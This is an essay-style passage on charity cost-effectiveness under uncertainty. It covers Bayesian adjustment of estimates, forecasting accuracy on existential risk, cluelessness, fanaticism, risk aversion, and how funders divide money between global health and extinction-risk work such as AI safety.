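Suppose an estimate is ten orders of magnitude above the centre of the prior, σ₀ is 1 and σₑ is 3. The weight on the estimate is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, so the adjusted value is only one order of magnitude above the centre. A project that seemed ten billion times as good as a typical one now seems ten times as good. An analyst who instead multiplied the estimate by 0.0001 to be safe would still rate the project a million times as good as a typical one. Karnofsky warns that discounts like this look conservative but may be far too small.

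The factor of ten is a median, so the true value is as likely to be above it as below it. Someone who maximises expected value needs the mean, which is higher because a log scale hides how large the upper values are. *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity*, a long reply to Karnofsky, makes this point. The mean is the median multiplied by

*e^(½ × s² × (ln 10)²), where s² = σ₀²σₑ² ÷ (σ₀² + σₑ²)*

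In the example, s² is 0.9, so the mean is about eleven times the median and 109 times the centre of the prior. The next table keeps the estimate and its error the same and varies the prior.

| Spread of the prior (orders of magnitude) | Weight on the estimate | Median, as a multiple of the prior's centre | Mean, as a multiple of the prior's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 109 |
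| 2 | 31% | 1,200 | 1.8 million |
| 3 | 50% | 100,000 | 15 billion |

In the last row, the correction raises the mean above the original estimate of ten billion, although it was meant to lower extravagant estimates. This happens because the prior is so wide that it gives even better projects enough probability to pull the mean up.

The centre of the prior matters too. If there are 10¹⁴ future lives, Greaves and MacAskill's AI project costs $1 per life and is 5,500 times as cost-effective as bednets. With a prior centred on bednets, a prior spread of 1 order of magnitude and an estimate error of 3, the adjusted mean is about 26 times as good as bednets. But GiveWell chose bednets because they were unusually good. If the prior is instead centred on a typical project, and that project is 100 times worse than bednets, the adjusted mean is only 0.4 times as good as bednets.

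Independent evidence reduces the adjustment. If nine independent estimates agreed, each with an error of three orders of magnitude, the error of their average would be one order of magnitude and its weight would rise from 10% to 50%. Published estimates of extinction risk provide much less independent evidence than this, because many of the people who made them had seen one another's figures.

Karnofsky doubted that anyone could choose the prior precisely enough to use the formula directly. He used it to justify preferring charities with strong evidence, and in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* he reported that GiveWell had found serious faults in a well-known set of figures on what aid achieves per dollar. Ben-Haim likewise asks where the probabilities in Smith and Winkler's method would come from. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Toru Kitagawa, with a colleague,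 have developed methods that correct for the bias introduced by picking the option with the best estimate. Using those methods requires knowing how large the errors are likely to be, which can be learned from a trial of bednets but not from a guess about AI.

### Whether a prior from charity fits extinction

*Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity* accepts that analysts should use priors but disputes the ones Karnofsky chose. Under a normal prior, a value ten standard deviations from the centre is about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely than the central value. Such a prior practically rules out a very effective project before anyone looks at the evidence. If the prior and the estimate are that far apart, one of them was probably wrong.

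Karnofsky based his prior partly on ordinary experience of how much people's actions achieve. The reply objects that nobody has observed effects that last longer than a lifetime, and that donors mostly see charities that aren't trying to do the most good per dollar. Seeing a million white swans in the northern hemisphere doesn't justify million-to-one odds that the first swan in the southern hemisphere will be white. A commenter pointed out that the United States has over a million non-profit organisations, so a one-in-a-million prior that any particular one is outstanding is reasonable, and another answered that very few of them aim to be outstanding.

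To see how strong such a prior is, suppose a coin always lands heads if a project would really protect a vast future, and is otherwise fair. Thirty heads in a row would multiply the odds that the project would do this by about a billion. Someone who would then be convinced can't have started with a probability far below one in a billion.

The reply also assumes that a project is worth either exactly its estimate or nothing. Greaves and MacAskill's AI project would then have a lower expected value than bednets only if the chance of its estimate being right were below one in 5,500. That is a strong argument against dismissing the project because its estimate is rough, but the model leaves out the chance that the project raises extinction risk.

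In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Toby Ord agreed that analysts should pull estimates towards a prior, and compared this to expecting a lower score from someone who has just got 150 on an IQ test. But he disagreed about the shape of the prior, arguing that even health programmes don't follow a log-normal curve, because some do harm and others save more money than they cost.

A heavier-tailed prior, which gives extreme values more probability, shrinks the expected value much less. Suppose someone is 99% sure that projects differ with a spread of one order of magnitude, as before, but gives a 1% chance to a class of projects with a spread of five orders. An estimate ten orders above the centre is about 18 times as likely to come from the wider class, so the chance that the project belongs to it rises to 16%. The median rises only from 10 to 17 times the centre. But the project now has an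 11% chance of being over a million times as good as the centre, which alone makes the mean more than 110,000 times the centre, compared with 109 without the wider class.

Karnofsky replied that he had never thought the adjustment ruled out work on extinction. He thinks it defeats the case for a charity that relies on the size of the stakes without strong evidence or argument that it can make a difference. The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles suggest. Both think a funder should look hard at whether a project works, but they still dispute how much weight to give a project whose effect nobody can observe.

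### How good the probability inputs are

Forecasters of weather or elections can improve because they soon find out whether they were right. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that forecasters of extinction get slow feedback and have few good short-term substitutes for it. The feedback is also one-sided, because anyone alive to score a forecast will find that extinction did not happen, whatever the risk was.

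Testing forecasts of rare events generally takes a great many questions. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters and another gives 0.1%. If none of them happens, the result favours the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1. It would take about 330 such questions, all without a disaster, to favour her by 20 to 1. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* collects results from shorter-range forecasts but does not offer a correction for long-range ones.

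The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 has begun to provide some evidence about forecasting accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not beat extending the trend.

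The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. That success doesn't carry over to extinction, because a rule that always predicts no catastrophe will be right every year until one happens.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
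|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

They made the opposite mistake on climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So an analyst can't correct these forecasts by assuming the forecasters always expect too little change.

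The AI results favour the experts, but not by enough to settle the argument about extinction. A funder who trusted both groups equally would put extinction risk at 3.5%, the average of their forecasts. If the four AI questions all measured the same thing, the speed of progress, they favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1 and the weighted average rises to 4.6%. If the questions were independent, the odds would be 65 to 1 and the average 5.9%. Either way, the estimate less than doubles. Even that may be too large a change, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about extinction.

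The next group of questions resolves in 2030. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people looked for questions resolving by then that would most change their minds. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Questions resolving by 2030 can test views about how AI develops before a catastrophe, but they can't show how often a dangerous system would go on to kill everyone.

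### Errors whose direction nobody knows

Shrinking an estimate assumes that the analyst knows roughly what a typical project achieves and how large the errors are. Sometimes the analyst doesn't know even the direction of an error. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, and Hilary Greaves set it out in a 2016 paper.

In the simplest case, a trivial choice has huge, unpredictable consequences. Going shopping today instead of tomorrow may change who meets whom, and so who is born for centuries afterwards. Greaves and MacAskill argue that such effects cancel out in expectation, because there is no reason to think that shopping today is more likely than shopping tomorrow to lead to a good future. They think AI safety work is different because it has an intended effect, and that it would be too pessimistic to insist it is no more likely to succeed than to make things worse.

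The cancelling argument fails when there are real reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Research on dangerous pathogens may produce a vaccine or start an outbreak. A safety programme may make AI safer or encourage companies to build it sooner. Some philosophers represent this kind of doubt with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a project will either cut the risk or raise it by the same amount, and a funder thinks any probability of success between 45% and 60% is reasonable. At 45% the project does harm in expectation, and at 60% it may be far better than bednets. If one option counts as better only when it is better on every probability in the set, neither option counts as better than the other.

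People may also fail to think of the considerations that matter most. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future. Bringing forward the scientific revolution might have been the most valuable thing they could have done, but they would more likely have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. Writers on unawareness distinguish two such failures, treating several possibilities as one and leaving a possibility out altogether.

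Greaves and MacAskill answer that every model simplifies, and that missing a distinction is like missing any other piece of information. They suggest adding a single entry for all the possibilities the analyst hasn't thought of. They add that a better project nobody has imagined doesn't make the known ones worse.

The catch-all entry allows the calculation to be completed, but someone has to give it a value. Suppose the effects that nobody has thought of are 100 times as large as a project's known benefit. If they are exactly as likely to be good as bad, they cancel out. If the chance that they are bad is 50.5% instead of 50%, they wipe out the known benefit. The result then depends on half a percentage point in a probability that the analyst, by definition, knows nothing about.

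Greaves and MacAskill respond to the charge that their numbers are arbitrary by arguing that some numbers are still unreasonable. Their example combines 10¹⁴ future lives, a 0.001% extinction risk from AI and a 0.001% relative reduction in that risk for $1 billion. Under these assumptions, spending $100 saves only 0.001 lives, fewer than spending it on bednets. But less extreme assumptions can give a worse result. With a constant extinction risk of 20% per century and Charles Jones's spending curve, their own AI estimate falls to about 0.00006 lives per $100, roughly one-sixteenth of the figure in their example. Each of these two assumptions has serious defenders, though one can reject the combination.

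Thorstad argues that cluelessness extends to work on extinction, which many writers hoped would escape the problem because people can identify present dangers and act on them. He found that leading estimates had mishandled three factors in their calculations: the difference between risk in one century and risk over all centuries, the background risk from other causes, and how populations change. Correcting any one of them could change the answer by orders of magnitude. If analysts missed three such factors, he argues, they have probably missed others, and no one can be confident that current models include the most important considerations.

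His three corrections all lower the value of extinction work, but this is only weak evidence that the next one will too, because he was looking for reasons why the estimates were too high. Other corrections raise the value. For example, counting the people whom a warning would save from a large but survivable asteroid impact makes the Spaceguard Survey about 50 times better for someone who cares only about present lives. Large past errors are good evidence that more remain, but much weaker evidence of their direction.

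### Which errors research can reduce

The easiest improvement is to check published work. Thorstad dropped a zero when he copied a pandemic estimate, and Vasco Grilo's mistaken exponent for wars changed one of his results by a factor of a thousand. Anyone with a spreadsheet could have found either mistake. Modelling risk and the length of the future together, instead of multiplying separate averages, also removes an error without any new data.

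Observation can reduce other errors. Astronomers can find the remaining asteroids with telescopes, and studies of ordinary outbreaks can show whether health spending prevents them. Neither method can show how many people will be alive in a million years, because that depends on choices nobody has made yet.

The formula for the weight on an estimate shows how much this limit matters. In the sensitivity analysis of the $1 billion pandemic project, the risk ranges over about four orders of magnitude and the relative cut over about three. If every order of magnitude within a range is equally likely, the standard deviation is the width of the range divided by about 3.5 (the square root of 12). The prior has a spread of one order of magnitude.

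| Comparison | Weight on the estimate now | Weight if research settled the risk and the relative cut |
|---|---|---|
| With bednets, 10¹⁴ to 10²⁴ future lives | 9% | 11% |
| With bednets, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸ future lives | 22% | 43% |
| With other extinction projects, where future lives cancel | 32% | 100% |

If the number of future lives could be anything from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁴, even perfect knowledge of pandemics would hardly make the comparison with bednets more reliable. But research on pandemics would be very useful to a funder who had already decided to work on extinction and was choosing which project to support.

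## Decision rules and how funders use the numbers

A funder who has corrected an estimate for error still needs a rule for acting on it. The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. Under that rule, even a tiny chance of a gain beats a certain benefit if the gain is large enough.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a hypothetical donor with $2,000. She can buy bednets, which would certainly prevent one death, or fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. Her donation has a tiny chance of making the research succeed and allowing infinitely many happy lives. The research has the higher expected value even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰ and the bednets would save a billion people.

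The problem also arises with finite stakes. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the claim that, for any sure gain, a gamble with any chance of winning above zero is better if its finite prize is large enough. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of preventing extinction is worth ten lives in expectation, so a funder who maximises expected value must prefer it to saving nine people for certain.

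### Accepting the gamble

Wilkinson defends fanaticism without assuming that expected value is the right rule. One of his arguments starts with saving one life for certain. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion people seems better, a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people seems better still, and so on. After about 21 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion. If every step is an improvement, this last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who disagrees must hold that at some point no number of extra lives can make up for a one-in-a-million relative cut in the chance of success. Wilkinson concedes that some people will find this easier to believe than fanaticism.

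His stronger arguments concern events that the donor cannot affect. One way to avoid fanaticism is to put a ceiling on value, so that each extra life counts for less as the total rises. The best choice today could then depend on how many good lives people led in ancient Egypt, and a donor might need to research that history before choosing a charity. Rules that ignore fixed facts about the past avoid this, but they have another problem when the donor is unsure of those facts. If she is uncertain enough about the ancient Indus Valley, she may have to choose the gamble, or leave the options unranked, even though she knows she would refuse the gamble if she learned what had happened there.

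A funder who accepts fanaticism may give up any amount of certain good for a chance that will almost surely come to nothing. A more speculative project with a larger imagined benefit could also always displace extinction work. According to an online summary of Wilkinson's paper, Greaves and MacAskill regard this objection as one of the strongest against their view, and suggest that perhaps we should be fanatical on balance. They rely on fanaticism only in part, since the estimated value in their AI example exceeds that of bednets even with 10¹⁴ future lives, all on Earth.

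### Ignoring very small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton thinks we should ignore outcomes that are unlikely enough. His best argument is that people live only once. The classic defence of expected value is that it works well over many repeated choices, but nobody makes enough choices for tiny chances to average out. With a one-in-a-million chance of success, a person would need about 693,000 attempts to have even odds of at least one success, which would take about 1,900 years at one attempt a day.

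Wilkinson replies that the state of the world depends on the choices of countless people, so their gambles can average out even if one person's cannot. This argument works for many separate gambles, such as donations to thousands of medical research projects. It works less well for extinction, because everyone who funds AI safety is betting on the same event. Together they can raise the chance of preventing extinction, but their results don't average out.

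Another philosopher, Nick Smith, argues that no one can assign perfectly precise probabilities, so a reasonable rule must let people treat a small enough probability as zero. Wilkinson answers that the cut-off would then need the same tolerance, so if people may ignore anything below some probability, they may also ignore anything below twice that probability, then three times, and eventually everything.

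There is also no obvious cut-off below which to ignore a probability. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day. Wilkinson uses psychological experiments to show that intuition is a poor guide. In one, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as with a 1-in-a-million chance. In another, some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

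A fixed cut-off also makes the answer depend on how the funder divides her money. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion of AI safety work cuts extinction risk by one in 100,000. A funder who ignores chances below one in a million would count that reduction if she made a single grant. If she split the money into 100 grants of $10 million and judged each one alone, each would cut the risk by only one in 10 million, and she would ignore them all.

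### A limit from background uncertainty

Christian Tarsney has proposed a middle course based on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Compared on their own, neither saving one life for certain nor taking a long shot at a far larger benefit dominates the other. But the donor cares about the total value in the world, which she is very unsure about whatever she does. When she adds that uncertainty to both options, the long shot can dominate.

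Here is a simple example. Suppose her uncertainty about the rest of the world follows a symmetrical curve whose tails fall exponentially, with a scale of *b* lives. A chance *p* of saving *V* lives then dominates saving one life for certain if

*p ≥ (1 − e^(−1/b)) ÷ (1 − e^(−V/b))*

If *b* is a million and *V* is 1,000, the chance must be at least one in 1,000, as expected value requires. As *V* grows far beyond a million, the required chance levels off at about one in a million. So the donor must follow expected value in ordinary choices, but she never has to accept a chance smaller than about one in a million, however large the prize.

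The limit depends on the donor's view of the background. If her uncertainty has a scale of 10¹⁵ lives, the limit drops to 10⁻¹⁵ and rules out very little. If her uncertainty follows a normal curve, whose tails fall faster, the long shot never dominates. When neither option dominates, the rule allows either. It also makes her duties depend on distant events she can't affect, which Wilkinson finds hard to accept.

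### Which estimates involve tiny probabilities

One donor usually has only a tiny effect on the risk of extinction, even though the risk itself is not tiny on most estimates. The table uses figures from earlier sections.

| What the probability describes | Probability |
|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe within a century (Ord) | 1 in 6 |
| Extinction by 2100 (superforecasters) | 1 in 100 |
| $400 billion government package prevents a global catastrophe (Shulman and Thornley) | 1 in 1,000 |
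| $1 billion of AI safety work prevents an existential catastrophe (Greaves and MacAskill) | 1 in 100,000 |
| The whole Spaceguard Survey prevents extinction | 1 in 2.8 billion |
| $100 of AI safety work prevents an existential catastrophe | 1 in a trillion |
| $1 million grant prevents extinction (Tarsney) | 1 in 50 trillion |
| $100 of bednets saves a life | 1 in 55 |

A government that accepts Shulman and Thornley's figures can ignore the debate about fanaticism, because people routinely act on risks of one in 1,000. A small donor can't, unless she counts her gift as part of a larger effort. Ten million people giving $100 each would together have a one in 100,000 chance of making a difference, which is still below Buffon's cut-off.

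Some estimates involve a second small probability, the chance that survival leads to a vast future. Rethink Priorities examined 18 premises behind the time of perils and concluded that anyone who relies on that argument alone must let probabilities below 1% drive their decisions. That is hardly fanatical, since sensible people insure against a 1% chance of disaster. The charge of fanaticism applies much better to a one-in-a-trillion credence in a settled Milky Way, which can produce Greaves and MacAskill's main figure of 10²⁴ lives. This objection matters for asteroids and pandemics, which need at least 10¹³ future lives to beat bednets, but not for their AI estimate, which needs only 18 billion.

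### Aversion to risk and ambiguity

Many people don't maximize expected value even when no probability is tiny. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* describes a choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The second saves more lives on average (12 instead of 9.9), but many people would choose the first. The paper distinguishes three attitudes: wanting especially to avoid the worst states of the world, disliking spending money that achieves nothing or does harm (risk aversion about making a difference), and being cautious about acting on very uncertain probabilities (ambiguity aversion).

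The report applies these attitudes to malaria nets, campaigns to free hens from cages, improvements to the lives of farmed shrimp, and two kinds of project to reduce extinction risk. The riskier kind of extinction project has a higher expected value but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire.

| Attitude | Effect on extinction projects |
|---|---|
| None (expected value) | 5 to 100 times as cost-effective as the next best option if the benefits last 10,000 to 100,000 years, and about level with hen campaigns if they last 100 to 1,000 years |
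| Avoiding the worst | Much the same as expected value |
| Ambiguity aversion | The riskier project falls sharply and eventually becomes worse than doing nothing, while a project unlikely to backfire can remain good |
| Aversion about making a difference | A small amount makes the riskier project worse than doing nothing, and a moderate amount does the same to the safer one |

In one of the models, a donor should not fund any of the extinction projects if she would give up saving 10 people for certain only for at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000. Under expected value, a 1% chance would be enough to justify the same trade.

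That model ranks the outcomes from worst to best and gives extra weight to the worst. If the weight on the chance of a gain is *p* raised to a fixed power, the 3% answer implies a power of about 1.31. A 1% chance of a gain then counts for about a quarter of its face value, and a one-in-100,000 chance counts for 1/37 of it. A chance of harm counts for more than its face value. For this donor, a project with a six-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction is worse than doing nothing, even if it is 50 times as likely to prevent extinction as to cause it.

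Hen campaigns did well under almost every attitude to risk. They relieved more than ten times as much suffering per dollar as malaria nets prevented, and their estimated value was negative only at the highest level of one kind of risk aversion. This ranking depends on Rethink Priorities' own estimates of how much hens can suffer, and someone who gives hens no moral weight would rank the causes very differently.

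Caution can also justify splitting a donation. A small donor who maximises expected value should give everything to the best charity, but *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving* shows that avoiding risk and avoiding ambiguity can each be a good reason to divide the money. Suppose one charity works only if a certain theory is true, another works only if it is false, and the theory's probability could be anything from 30% to 70%. Giving everything to one charity may leave only a 30% chance of doing any good, while an even split guarantees half the benefit of giving everything to the charity that works.

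### Simulating every cause in one model

Rethink Priorities has also built a cross-cause model that estimates, in years of healthy human life, what $1,000 achieves in global health, animal welfare and extinction prevention. For animals, the model multiplies the benefit by the probability that the species is conscious and by its capacity for welfare.

The model is a Monte Carlo simulation that draws 150,000 random sets of inputs from ranges users choose. It also randomly determines whether key events happen, such as a campaign failing or a safety project backfiring. In most runs, an extinction project changes nothing, either because no catastrophe was coming or because the project failed to stop one. In a few, humanity survives for thousands of years and settles the galaxy. In others, the project itself causes extinction.

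When the model allowed for a long future, the average estimate for extinction work swung between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 runs to the next, and settled only after billions of runs. The average swung because such projects rarely change the outcome. If a project has a one-in-a-million chance of changing whether humanity survives, there is an 86% chance that 150,000 runs will not include a single case where it does.

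Rethink Priorities found that the value of work to reduce extinction risk depended mostly on two inputs, the time until extinction and the speed of space settlement. Almost any chance of fast settlement, however small, gave this work an extremely high value. But the model draws each input independently. If projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would settle space quickly, the work might be massively harmful on average. By default, the model therefore stops counting value after 1,000 years. This makes the results more stable but removes most of the reason for thinking extinction work is unusually valuable.

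Rethink Priorities still calculates expected value but now also applies risk-averse rules, to find projects that do well under all of them. Its example is again hen campaigns, which are not the worst option under any of the rules when it counts only the next few generations.

### How funders divide their money

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of extinction work, doesn't choose between causes with a single calculation. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025 and that its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million to $157 million. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts grants for people and farm animals at over $400 million.

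When Coefficient Giving changed its name in 2025, it kept separate leaders for global catastrophic risks and for global health and wellbeing, and staff use different methods in each. For health and wellbeing, they convert different benefits into common terms so that they can compare a vaccine with a programme against lead poisoning. For catastrophic risks, they find formal estimates for each grant "less illuminating", so they set intermediate goals, compare projects by judgement and rank them (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

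Coefficient Giving sets the budgets for these areas by dividing money between sets of assumptions about what matters and how change happens. *Worldview Diversification* lists four: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and a view that includes animals. Each gets money according to how credible the organisation finds it overall. In an older plan, Open Philanthropy expected at least half of all available capital to go to causes that improve the long-term future.

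Chappell (2024), in *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking*, supports dividing the money but thinks the funder's list at the time justified it poorly. He thinks it would take a better account to explain why human health charities should get substantial support when they compete with animal welfare and extinction work.

GiveWell relies far more on explicit estimates. It compares grants with a standard yardstick and sets its threshold at the level where it expects to be able to fund everything above it. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell lowered the threshold from 8 times the yardstick to 6 because it expects to have more money to give. The change may allow about $90 million of extra grants this year.

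GiveWell's staff rate its $276 million grant for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo at 16 times the yardstick. If all the grant's benefits are proportional to the deaths it averts, it would still meet the threshold of 6 times the yardstick if it averted only about 25,000 (6/16) of the expected 67,000 deaths, at a cost of about $11,000 each. Under the old threshold of 8 times, it would have had to avert about 33,500 deaths, at about $8,200 each.

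That $11,000 is close to what the least effective grant now costs per death averted. Using it instead of the $5,500 average halves the risk reduction that extinction work needs to break even. For someone who counts only present people, $1 billion would have to cut extinction risk by about 0.0011 percentage points. Greaves and MacAskill assume almost the same figure for AI safety, 0.001 percentage points.

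Other advisers describe their work on catastrophic risks mainly in terms of projects and strategies. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports directing over $50 million in 2025 to more than 50 projects, including work on AI policy and nuclear weapons. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* on its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund groups grants under aims such as strengthening diplomatic channels.

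### One measure for every cause

Vasco Grilo, whose severity model favours saving lives in normal times, thinks funders should drop the separate standards and judge all projects by one measure, such as years of healthy life gained per dollar. His main argument is that saving a child from malaria also affects the far future, so a funder who counts long-term effects for extinction work but not for bednets applies two rules to the same kind of benefit. He makes the same criticism of Rethink Priorities' model, which leaves out the long-term effects of saving lives today.

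Coefficient Giving's chief objection is moral. It doubts that a common measure of value exists, because people disagree about what kinds of things matter as well as how much they matter. Someone who values bonds between living people and someone who adds up welfare over millions of years can't settle their dispute by gathering more data. The organisation admits that this view is controversial and that its policy will fail to maximise good by any one standard.

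It also gives practical reasons for funding several areas. Each area has a limited number of excellent projects, so a funder who puts everything into one area soon has to fund weaker projects. Working in several areas also makes it easier to change course when the evidence changes.

Diminishing returns are a reason to spread money across areas, but not a reason to avoid a common measure, because a funder with a single measure would also spread its money once the best projects in each area had enough. Coefficient Giving itself tries to make the last dollar do equal good within areas and "sometimes across" them. The moral objection does support separate standards, and it applies most strongly to animals and future people.

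But funders still have to trade one cause against another. If Coefficient Giving moved $100 million from bednets to AI safety, about 18,000 fewer people would survive at GiveWell's average price. Someone who counts only present lives should approve the move only if it cuts extinction risk by at least 0.00023 percentage points. Stating that figure would let others see what the funder is assuming, though it would not settle the moral question.

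### How far the case for extinction work extends

A high estimated value for the next dollar doesn't justify spending without limit. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) distinguish the minimal claim that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources to reducing extinction risks from technology from a more expansive one. The expansive claim is that effects on the far future should determine nearly every choice, even if the world were already spending more than half its income on improving it. They think the usual calculations support only the minimal claim.

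One reason is that the calculations cover few projects. Greaves and Tarsney see a plausible case for some that are left out, such as investing money for future philanthropists to spend, or speeding up space settlement. They doubt that faster economic growth would do much for the long term, because welfare on Earth will probably level off anyway. Lasting improvements to values or institutions might matter enormously, but any estimate of their effect would rest almost entirely on judgement.

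Most decisions also offer no chance to fund extinction work. A transport minister, for example, can't give the bus budget to AI safety researchers. Greaves and Tarsney consider the argument that every choice still has small effects on growth, education or savings, and that a vast future makes even these effects decisive. They find it suggestive but inconclusive, since it works only if the stakes are astronomical, not just large.

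Their calculation of how much to spend shows the same dependence. They assume logarithmic returns, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. The world spends about $1 billion a year on existential risk, or 0.001% of its income. Suppose an extra dollar there does *k* times as much good as a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year. Giving everyone in the world $500 would take 4% of world income. The best split between consumption, shared equally, and risk reduction is therefore 4% to *k* × 0.001%, and the share for risk reduction is

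*k ÷ (k + 4,000)*

| Advantage of risk reduction today (*k*) | Best share of world income | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25% | $250 billion |
| 100 | 2.4% | $2.4 trillion |
| 1,000 | 20% | $20 trillion |
| 10,000 | 71% | $71 trillion |

Greaves and Tarsney give the first and last rows, and the other two follow from the same formula. They report that some people who give priority to the far future believe the advantage is 10 or less, while others believe it is 10,000 or more. In the first case, the world should raise its spending to 250 times the current level and no further. In the second, everyone would live on about $3,600 a year.

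The figures assume that returns stay logarithmic at levels of spending far beyond any experience. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who argued for logarithmic returns, expected them only when spending is neither very small nor very large. If the best projects run out sooner than logarithmic returns imply, the optimal share of spending is smaller, and even a 10,000-fold advantage today would justify only a modest programme.

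High spending on reducing extinction risk need not mean hardship. Greaves and Tarsney describe one world in which most people work in asteroid defence or AI safety and live on rice and beans. In another, targeted projects like these soon run out, and the best remaining ways to reduce risk are good government, education and prosperity, which also help people alive today. They find the first world somewhat less plausible, because such severe demands would lead to burnout, backlash and conflict.
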